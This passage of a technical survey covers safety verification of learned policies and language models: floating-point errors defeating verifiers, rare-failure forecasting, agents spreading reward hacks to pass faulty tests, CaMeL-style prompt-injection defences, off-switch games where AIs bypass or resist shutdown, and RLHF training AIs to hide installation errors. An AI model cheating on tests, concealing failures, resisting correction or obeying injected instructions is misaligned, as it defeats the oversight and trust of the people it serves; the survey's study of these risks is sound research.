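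Advisories that are each reasonable can still lead to a near collision when the pilot responds late. Julian and Kochenderfer let the pilot follow any advisory from the last three seconds, and many near collisions became reachable. Suppose the intruder is just above, so the network advises a descent. The pilot, still following an older advisory, climbs past the intruder. Now the intruder is below and the network advises a climb, but the pilot may have just begun to descend. Each advisory suits the positions at that moment and would pass a step-wise check. The proof worked again when the system was limited to one reversal of its advice.

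The proof for HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, was more fragile. It took 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. It guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet if the intruder flew straight and the pilot turned at exactly the expected rate, but it failed under small deviations. New networks that alert more often tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second, whereas the design MDP allows an intruder to turn by up to 1 degree per second. With position errors of 5% there was no proof, because in many cells the networks could advise both a strong left and a strong right turn. The intruder also had to be slower than the other aircraft. At equal speeds, the method could not rule out the intruder chasing the other aircraft into a near collision.

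### Turning a policy into a Markov chain

Probabilistic model checking keeps the probabilities that Julian and Kochenderfer replaced with ranges. Once a policy fixes the choice of action in every state, an MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next state. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) describes how to build this chain from a trained network. The program starts in the initial state, queries the network for an action, adds every state that action can lead to, and repeats these steps from each new state until no more appear.

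A model checker such as Storm or PRISM then computes the probability of an event, for example to check whether the probability of ever crashing is below 0.1. The method needs only the network's output in each state, so the number of layers does not limit it. But the states and actions must be discrete, and the policy must have no memory.

A small chain can be solved by hand. A delivery drone hovers above a landing pad. Its policy is to descend and then, when it is low over the pad, to land. The landing succeeds with probability 0.90. With probability 0.08 a gust lifts the drone back to its hovering height, and with probability 0.02 it crashes. Let h be the probability of an eventual crash from the hovering state and l the same probability from the low state. Then

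h = l

l = 0.02 + 0.08 h

so h = 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2.2%. The horizon can be unlimited because the flight ends, like the robot's walk to the door. Storm and PRISM solve equations of the same kind for chains with many thousands of states.

### When the policy samples its actions

Many learning algorithms produce a network that gives each action a probability, and the agent draws its action from this distribution. An earlier version of the chain-building method always followed the most probable action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, include every action that the agent might draw. If π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

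Σₐ π(a|s) · P(s, a, s′)

Suppose that when the drone is low over the pad, its network picks "land" with probability 0.95 and "cut the motors" with probability 0.05. Cutting the motors leads to a crash half the time and to a landing otherwise. The probability of a crash on each attempt is now 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.044, and the probability of returning to the hover is 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.076. The total risk of a crash is 0.044 / 0.924, or about 4.8%. A proof that assumes the network always picks its most probable action would still give 2.2%, less than half the actual risk.

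Gross and Spieker compared the two calculations on policies trained for simplified games.

| Question | Most probable action: probability, states | Sampled action: probability, states |
|---|---|---|
| Does a chicken get across a road? | 0.70, 123 | 0.70, 496 |
| Does the agent hit an obstacle within 100 steps? | 0.84, 625 | 0.84, 15,625 |
| Does a climber ever hit a falling object? | 0, 8,192 | 1, 40,960 |

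The difference did not matter in the first two games, but in the third, a policy that appeared perfectly safe was certain to fail. The question there has no time limit, so a small chance of an unlucky draw probably has the same effect as the slip on the one-row ledge. Sampling also made the check slower. For the obstacle task, the time rose from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes, most of it spent building the chain.

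Networks usually compute action probabilities with the softmax function, which never gives exactly zero. A policy that samples from these probabilities is therefore surely safe only if every possible sequence of actions is safe, whatever the network has learned. Training can make a dangerous action rare but cannot exclude it. A designer can exclude it by having the policy always take the most probable action, which is the version the proof covers, or by adding a shield that removes unsafe actions before sampling. Always taking the most probable action performs worse where randomness is useful, such as against an opponent or when part of the state is hidden.

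### From unlimited time to a few steps

Games with a few thousand states are much easier to check than a car or a pendulum, whose state is continuous. A series of papers by Edoardo Bacci and David Parker shows how safety proofs for such continuous systems change when probabilities are added.

*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) considers policies that always take the highest-scoring action. Disturbances may take any value within fixed limits and have no probabilities. The method computes a set that contains every state reachable in the next step, and repeats this until no new states appear. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system stays safe indefinitely.

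The shape of the sets can affect whether a proof succeeds. In one task, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. A box gives each variable its own range. If the car in front is between 100 and 140 metres along the road and the follower is between 90 and 120, the box includes states in which the cars have crashed, even if the real gap never falls below 10 metres. Octagons can also bound the gap, but they still bound each car's position, which keeps increasing, so the sets never stop changing and never form an invariant. The proofs succeeded with a shape that the team designed by hand, which bounds the gap and ignores the absolute positions.

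The method proved all 11 policies for a bouncing ball and 20 of 22 policies for a car following another car safe, within five minutes each. When the car's readings of distance and speed could be wrong by up to 0.05, it proved only 5 of the 22 safe. Of the 6 policies for balancing a pole on a cart, it proved 3 or 4 safe, depending on the length of a time step. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units.

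The other policies may also be safe, because the computed sets can contain states that the system never reaches. Falsification, by contrast, searches for failing runs. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out that it can find faults but gives no guarantee when it finds none.

An earlier paper, Bacci and Parker's *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds random faults. The network is again deterministic, but the machine carries out each action twice by mistake with probability 0.2. Bacci and Parker group the continuous states into boxes and split each box into parts where the network chooses the same action. The boxes become the states of a finite MDP. The MDP's choices represent the unknown position inside a box, and the model checker assumes the worst case, which gives an upper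 bound on the risk.

These bounds cover only seven steps. For a pendulum, the MDP grew to about 225,000 states after 50 rounds of splitting, and the initial calculation for a pole on a cart used up to 75,000 states. The pendulum task took about 50 minutes and the cart task about 30. For some starting positions of the pendulum, the bound was zero, so no combination of faults could make it fail within seven steps.

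Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn to policies that sample their actions in an environment without faults. The action probabilities now vary from point to point inside a box, so each transition has an interval of probabilities. As in a robust MDP, the calculation uses the worst values. The bounds on the probability of failure depended heavily on the shape and size of the sets:

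| Task | Steps | Lowest bound | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, wide range of starts | 20 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Car following another | 7 | 0.031 | 0.62 |
| Pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

These are all valid upper bounds, so the true risk for the car is at most 3.1%, and the bound of 62% is at least 20 times too high. The tighter bound took 152 minutes to compute and the looser one took 29. The horizons are typically the longest the method could handle in three hours. Seven steps of driving last 0.7 seconds if each step is a tenth of a second, as in the 2021 paper.

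The bound of zero for the ball doesn't show that training made the policy safer, because an untrained network would also have passed. Softmax gives every action some probability, so a risk of exactly zero means that no sequence of actions could have stopped the ball within 20 steps.

Better software could extend these horizons, but in general it could not restore the guarantee for unlimited time. If the chance of a crash through unlucky random actions never drops below some positive level, the car is certain to crash eventually, like the robot on the ledge. The 2021 proofs avoid this problem only because their policies never choose actions at random.

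### How far the methods reach

Marzari and colleagues compare verification methods and mark only three as multi-step. All the others concern single decisions. Two of the three, neural Lyapunov methods and Online CBF, rely on certificates from control theory, which for Online CBF are barrier functions. The third, PL-MDP, bounds the probability that a requirement holds over a whole run. The comparison omits the multi-step methods of Bacci and of Julian and Kochenderfer.

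Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification, so it is hard to tell how large a system the methods can handle. They say scale is the main obstacle, because the set of states to consider grows quickly as a proof covers more steps of the policy acting in its environment.

Step-wise tools have shared benchmarks and an annual competition. On reinforcement learning tasks, tools that propagate bounds handled large numbers of checks better than exact solvers did. Some tools also map every input that leads to an unsafe action. On a vertical collision avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to build this map. RF-ProVe, a method with a probabilistic guarantee, covered 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. An engineer can use such a map to see where to retrain the network or add a shield, but it does not show whether the aircraft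 will ever reach the unsafe region.

Policies with memory, which agents often need when part of the state is hidden, are even harder to verify because the next action depends on an internal state built up from all past observations. A verifier should consider only the internal states that real histories can produce. According to Marzari and colleagues, current approximations usually also include impossible ones, so they can report failures that would never happen. Transformers, the networks behind language models, pose a further difficulty because their internal calculations do not break down into linear cases as those of ReLU networks do.

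## Networks whose own output varies from run to run

The verifiers for the collision avoidance networks treated each network as a function on real numbers, with one exact output for every input. A deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits. The hardware may also add the same numbers in a different order on another run, which changes the rounding errors. Language models usually vary much more, because they draw each token at random. A proof about one exact output may therefore not cover what the network does in use.

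### Rounding and the order of additions

Single precision, a common number format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits. After 2^24 (16,777,216), the next number it can represent is 16,777,218. A computer that works out 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right in single precision rounds the first sum back to 2^24, so the result is 0. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits and gives the correct answer, 1. Changing the order to 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 also gives 1, even in single precision.

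Each neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of products, so small errors of this kind occur throughout a network. They can change its decision when two classes have almost equal scores. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used such errors to find counterexamples to guarantees from MIPVerify, a verifier that checks that an image classifier gives the same label to every image close to a given one. They darkened an image until MIPVerify only just declared it safe. They then took the nearby image on which the network was least certain and repeatedly changed its pixels by at most 0.0000002, on a scale from 0 to 1, until the network misclassified it. Different routines for running the same network made different errors, so they had to search separately for each one.

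Some verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the range they compute always contains the exact output. Such a verifier is sound for the exact network, meaning that whatever it declares safe is safe. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that it can still be unsound for the deployed network. For example, computing 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 from left to right in single precision involves no rounding error, so the verifier's range contains only the number 2. If the deployed network starts with 2^24 and then adds the ones separately, each is lost to rounding and the result is 0, which is outside the range.

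A verifier can avoid the problem if it knows the precision, the rounding rule and the order of additions in the deployed network, and follows them exactly. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover the lowest and highest results over all possible orders. Szász and colleagues showed that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find these extremes. They suspect that finding them in general is NP-hard.

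They also tested eight verifiers on 100 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The four test networks were deliberately built to misbehave only under a certain precision or order of additions. Every verifier missed the misbehaviour in at least two of them, so none was sound in every deployment. One network, run with the same software on the same graphics processor, classified 98.11% of images correctly in batches of ten but only 0.11% one at a time. The hardest network for the verifiers never misbehaved in any of the eight environments the team tried, although some orders of addition would have made it do so.

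### Certificates that allow for rounding

Ordinary networks are much less fragile. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a fast check that certifies an image if

m > L · ε

Here m is the margin, the gap between the scores of the top class and a competing one. L limits how quickly that gap can change with the input, and ε is the largest change to the image that the certificate covers. Murray found false certificates for three normally trained image classifiers, but only for changes of about 0.000002 or less, far too small to matter. A search at the usual values of ε found none. When Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, the search found false certificates for 24, 204 and 370 test images on the three networks, although the networks' accuracy had hardly changed.

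A larger L cannot fix this, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the L of the exact network and subtracts the rounding errors separately:

m − L · ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

E₁ limits the effect of rounding on the margin at the original image, and E₂ limits it at every image within ε. Both follow from a standard limit on the error in a sum of n products, which is at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, apart from a tiny allowance for numbers close to zero. In single precision u is 2^−24, so for 3,072 products the factor is about 0.018%. The limit holds for any order of additions, so the certifier does not need to know the order. (Murray's computer-checked proof covers one fixed order.)

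The table shows the percentage of test inputs that each version of the check certified. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision to measure the rounding errors instead of assuming worst-case values.

| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding partly measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
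| Characters, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The guarantee has little downside on most tasks. CIFAR-10 is the exception because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, and its inputs are very large compared with the changes to be certified. In half precision, which keeps only 11 binary digits, the method certified nothing. The method also assumes standard rounding, and Murray leaves specialised hardware routines to future work.

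### The same prompt at temperature zero

Software divides each token's score by the temperature setting before converting the scores into probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores 2 and 1. The model picks the higher-scoring token with probability 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and over 99.99% at 0.1. At temperature zero there is no random draw, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

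Even at temperature zero, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which a large Qwen3 model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Because each token depends on the ones before it, a difference in one token can lead to very different answers.

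Thinking Machines found that a language model's output varies from run to run mainly because the batch size changes. A server processes requests from several users together, and its software splits up the additions differently for small and large batches. The rounding errors in one user's answer therefore depend on how busy the server is. A common alternative explanation is that the cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order and their results are added as they arrive. However, language models normally generate text without any operation that adds numbers in order of arrival, and repeating the same multiplication on the same processor gives exactly the same result.

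From the user's point of view, the batch size is nondeterministic, so a proof about the model's answers would have to cover every batch size the server might use. The differences between the Feynman answers were harmless, but server load could also determine whether a model refuses a dangerous request or complies with it when the two responses are nearly tied.

The company's fix adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and with it all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. A fixed order also removes one obstacle to sound verification, although a new processor or software version may still change the results.

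Getting the same answer on every run makes failures easier to reproduce, but not less likely. If a model always answers a prompt the same way at temperature zero, a dangerous answer will recur every time the prompt is used, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of all prompts.

### What a test without failures can show

Suppose a model fails on each query with probability p, independently of the others. It gets through n queries without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. A test of n queries without a failure therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. (The limit for the ledge robot's slips was slightly higher, about 3.7/n, because that interval was two-sided.)

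After 3,000 queries without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean a million failures over a billion queries. Even after a million queries without a failure, the rate could still be high enough to cause 3,000 failures over a billion queries. Showing that a billion queries will cause at most one failure on average would take three billion tests without a failure.

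Counting failures ignores how close the model came to failing on each query. A model that refuses a request once may comply if someone repeats it often enough. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore estimate the probability p of an unwanted output for each test query. For a specific output, they can calculate p directly from the model's token probabilities. They then forecast the highest p in a much larger set of queries:

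1. They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. They take the ten highest scores in the test set and note how rare each one is, such as 1 query in 100 or 1 in 1,000.
3. They fit a straight line to these scores against the logarithm of the rarity. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, predicts such a line for many distributions.
4. They extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

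Suppose the line gives p = 10^−6 for the worst query in 100 and p = 10^−4 for the worst in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies the exponent by 2/3. The forecast is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000, although the test would probably have produced no failures.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 2024 Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, for which they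 varied the model's standing instructions instead of the request. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05.

Most of the tests on dangerous substances measured the probability of one particular wording of the harmful answer, so they missed other wordings. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, but real attackers change their queries when they learn what works. Developers can use the forecasts to anticipate failures that ordinary testing would miss, but not to set an upper limit on the risk.

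### Copies that fail together

The 3/n rule assumes that failures are independent. Many arguments for using several AI agents to check one another make the same assumption. If each agent misses a problem with probability 10%, three independent agents all miss it with probability 0.1%. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly when agents see one another's work.

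The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so any correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to write code solely to pass a test, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Vaid counted it as cheating if an agent wrote such code to pass the faulty test. The study consisted of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

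When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' code, with a label showing whether the automatic tests had accepted it. Of the agents whose record contained cheating code that the tests had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

Suppose one agent cheats with probability 7%, its code is accepted, and three others then read it and each cheat with probability 94%. All four cheat with probability 0.07 × 0.94³, or about 5.8%. If each cheated independently with probability 7%, the chance of all four cheating would be 0.07⁴, or 0.0024%. The true risk is about 2,400 times as high, even though each agent working alone behaves as the single-agent test predicted. The accumulation formula for the ledge also fails, because an agent's chance of cheating can exceed 7% once it has seen an accepted cheat.

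Rejecting cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Agents can also fail together without seeing any cheating, because a sentence in every agent's instructions can raise the failure rate of all of them. When Vaid told some single agents that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record and were not given that sentence.

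Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Agents were not randomly assigned cheating neighbours in the later rounds, so other influences may explain part of this gap. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

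The effect varied widely with the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When the honest agents in the networks posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, instead of 30%. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the figures may not apply to other work.

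Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a group of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, and concludes that safety properties of single agents often do not carry over to groups.

### Deterministic checks around a random model

Some guarantees need no failure probability for the model at all. They come from ordinary software that limits what the model's output can do. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page in the hope that an AI agent will read and obey them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the system works:

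1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. A quarantined model, which cannot use any tools, reads the untrusted data and extracts the values that the plan needs.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies fixed rules to these labels and either allows or blocks the call.

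Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that a meeting is at 3pm. An attacker has posted a message in the channel with a false address and an instruction to forward the user's files. The quarantined model may return the false address, but it cannot add a step to the plan, so it cannot forward the files. If a rule requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, the interpreter also blocks the email to the false address. The same rule would block an email to Bob's real address, because that address comes from the same channel.

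CaMeL's protection holds whatever value the quarantined model returns, even if the attack fools that model, much as a shield allows for any wind. Sampling, rounding and correlated failures therefore do not weaken it. It does depend on the interpreter, the labels and the rules being correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that features of Python, such as errors that interrupt a program's normal flow, make strong guarantees about information flow difficult. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents a similar system, FIDES, which stops an agent from taking consequential actions based on untrusted data.

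*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof for a small programming language in which agents can call a language model. It proves a form of noninterference, the property that untrusted data has no influence on trusted results. Because the model samples its output, the theorem guarantees that changing the untrusted data does not change the probability distribution of the trusted results. It does not cover what someone could learn from whether the program finishes.

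Controlling where data goes does not make the plan correct. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their extension, CaMeLoT, with a small Claude model on 97 ordinary tasks without any attack. In 22 tasks, both systems allowed a plan that did not do what the user wanted. In another 17, both blocked the plan, so the security rules also made the systems less useful.

CaMeL's rules also check one tool call at a time, so they cannot easily express a requirement such as "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or passed on". CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, converts the whole plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker to test such requirements before any tool runs. If the plan fails, the privileged model uses the counterexample to try to repair it. In a test based on a security team's work, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught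 one. The requirements were chosen to be beyond CaMeL's reach, so the comparison shows what CaMeLoT adds rather than how often CaMeL fails in practice.

A correct plan can still go wrong if it depends on the model's judgement. In one of the CaMeLoT tests, the user asks the agent to look through bank transactions and change the password if anything seems suspicious. An attacker who can write a transaction's description may be able to influence that decision. The new password comes from the user, so a rule that checks only its source would allow the change. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgement manipulation, and notes that it works even if the agent never mistakes data for an instruction, because the agent has to read the data to decide.

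Dongol (2026) points out in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that full noninterference would rule out such influence, but also most useful agents. Dongol instead compares an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and runtime checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if it leaks only what the imaginary one would also leak. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that an agent meets this standard if it permanently loses access to every tool an injection could misuse as soon as it first reads untrusted data. The theorem assumes that each injection causes only one tool call and that the occasions on which the model obeys are fixed in advance, so it does not cover attacks that steer the agent through several calls, each depending on the last.

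## The off-switch game with noisy or uninformed humans

CaMeL and similar systems limit what an AI can do, whatever its model outputs. Another approach is to give the AI a reason to accept correction. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. An AI with a fixed goal tends not to be corrigible, because it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved that an AI unsure what people want can have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

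In their game, the AI is considering an action whose value to a human is U. It has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human then either allows it or switches the AI off.

The AI wants what is best for the human, but it has only a probability distribution for U. The human knows U and allows the action exactly when U is positive, so deferring is worth max(U, 0). The proof that deferring is never worse takes one line:

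E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

This holds because max(U, 0) is never below U or 0, so its average can't be below the average of U or below 0. If the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

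### When the human makes mistakes

The human in this proof is deterministic, since the same U always leads to the same answer. Suppose instead that the human gives the wrong answer with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

For this to be better than acting, e must be below 0.4. At e = 0.5 the human's answer is a coin toss, and deferring is worth 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning, because if the shutdown has nothing to do with U, the AI learns nothing from it and has no reason to allow it.

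The limit of 0.4 is also the probability that the AI would be wrong to act. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the AI does better by deferring only if the human errs less often than the AI would. An AI that is 99% sure of its action therefore bypasses anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. As an AI learns more about what people want, it becomes surer and tolerates less human error. This is sometimes reasonable, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to a toddler on board.

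People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper therefore also considers a human who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 5, this human errs 12% of the time when U is 10 or −10, but 45% of the time when it is 1 or −1. The result is similar. The AI defers if it is unsure enough and the human is reliable enough.

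Designers can't solve the problem by making the AI as unsure as possible. An AI that is less sure than its evidence warrants is less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the AI can choose from.

### When the human sees less than the AI

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the human perfectly rational but lets the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. In its File Deletion Game, a human wants to delete some files, and the AI has a program that can do it. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the program is either legacy or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely. The human knows only the operating system version, and the AI knows only the type of code. The table shows the value of running the program. Not running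 it is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always defers, the human has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0 the program is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so the human agrees. The average payoff from always deferring is 1.

The best joint policy is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and to ask the human only when the code is modern. The human then knows that any code they are asked about is modern, and agrees to run it only on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4. The AI bypasses the human half the time, although the human makes no mistakes and both want the same outcome. The one-line proof does not apply because nobody knows U, so the human can't guarantee max(U, 0) in every case.

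Garber and colleagues argue that this policy could still be harmful even though it earns the human more, because the payoffs may not capture everything the human cares about. If legacy code did some damage on version 2.0 that the −1 payoff leaves out, the human would have no chance to object.

Always deferring is still optimal if the AI's observations add nothing to the human's. Formally, the AI's observation must be independent of the state given the human's observation. This can hold even if the human doesn't know the whole state. Always deferring is also optimal if the AI can tell the human everything it sees. In the File Deletion Game, the value of always deferring would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2 if the AI could send a message naming the type of code. Partial communication can instead make the AI defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message makes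 an AI that always deferred almost never defer.

Giving the human more information can also reduce deference. In a variant of the game there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the best policy is to always defer, which is worth 1. If the human sees the full number, always deferring is worth 7/6, but the AI does better by running type A without asking and deferring only for type B, which is worth 4/3.

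The full version number is most useful for type B, which loses 5 on version 1.0 and gains 3 on version 1.1. To use it, the human has to know that the code is type B, which the AI signals by asking only in that case. As a result, type A sometimes runs on version 1.1 and loses 2. A human who can't tell 1.0 from 1.1 gains too little from the signal to justify that loss. Garber and colleagues find the same effect with a human who draws no conclusions from being asked, so signalling doesn't fully explain it.

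### Wrong goals and costly questions

So far the AI has pursued the human's true payoff. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI whose programmers may have made a sign error in its reward function. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind the off-switch game. A risky action is worth 2 to the human in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe one is always worth 1. With probability 10%, the error is present and the AI values the −50 outcome at +54.

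The faulty AI prefers the risky action in both cases, so nothing the human says about which case applies will change its choice. It also ignores an order to shut down. It is unsure about the human's preferences, as recommended in work on the off-switch game, but it prefers the same action under every possibility it considers. This leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of games, or an average of 2.5 per game. The human can gain at most 2 in any other game, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does.

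If the programmers hard-code the AI to obey shutdown orders, the human can get an expected value of 0.9. But the loss returns if the AI finds a way to avoid the state where the order takes effect. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on one small, verified module, because an AI that relies on value learning needs a correct reward function and correct prior beliefs.

The game also assumes that asking the human doesn't reduce the payoff. If asking reduces it by c, deferring in the example with +10 and −10 is worth 6 − c, so the AI asks only if c is below 4. An AI that is 99% sure gets 9.8 from acting and 9.9 from deferring, so it acts without asking if c is above 0.1. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a household robot that asks before it picks up each mug or rinses each plate, which would make it corrigible but practically useless. The paper suggests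 that a robot which sometimes acts without asking, but still stops when told to, may be safe enough. That depends on the robot's confidence being well founded, unlike that of Carey's faulty AI.

Another problem is that repeated play can give the AI a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, the AI has two possible actions, and the human can reject the first only by ordering a shutdown. The AI learns from the order that the first action is bad, but the second might be good, so the AI stays on to propose the second. Freedman and Gleave fix this by adding a third reply, "wait", which rejects an action without ending the game. The AI then has no reason to resist a shutdown order.

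### Feedback from people who see only part of the outcome

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outcomes, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to score well on the reward model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people see only part of each outcome.

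In their example, an AI installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1, and may then try to install a second program. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The human sees only the log, and the AI can suppress error messages. A hidden failure subtracts a further r.

A failure that appears in the log has a total value of 1 − 5 = −4. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the human suspects a hidden failure with probability s, and otherwise assumes that the AI stopped after the driver. The human therefore values this log at 1 − s(5 + r), which is better than −4 whenever

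s < 5/(5 + r)

For r = 1 the limit is 83%, so even a human who is 80% sure that the installation failed when the log is silent will train the AI to hide its failures. If the installation succeeds half the time and s is 0.5, an AI that logs openly both earns and appears to earn 3.5. An AI that hides errors earns 3 but appears to earn 4.5, so training selects it. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

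Too much suspicion causes a different fault. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the AI should stop after the driver. With s = 0.9, however, stopping appears to be worth −4.4, while an open attempt appears to be worth −2.5, which is its true value. Training therefore selects the attempt, and the AI gives up real value to avoid looking bad. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that if the observation is a fixed function of the state, and training selects a suboptimal policy over a truly optimal one, the selected policy shows at least one of these two faults.

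Randomness in what people see does less harm here than missing information. The problem in the example arises even though the log is deterministic. If observations are noisy but lose no information on average, and people interpret them correctly, then enough comparisons determine the value of every outcome up to a constant.

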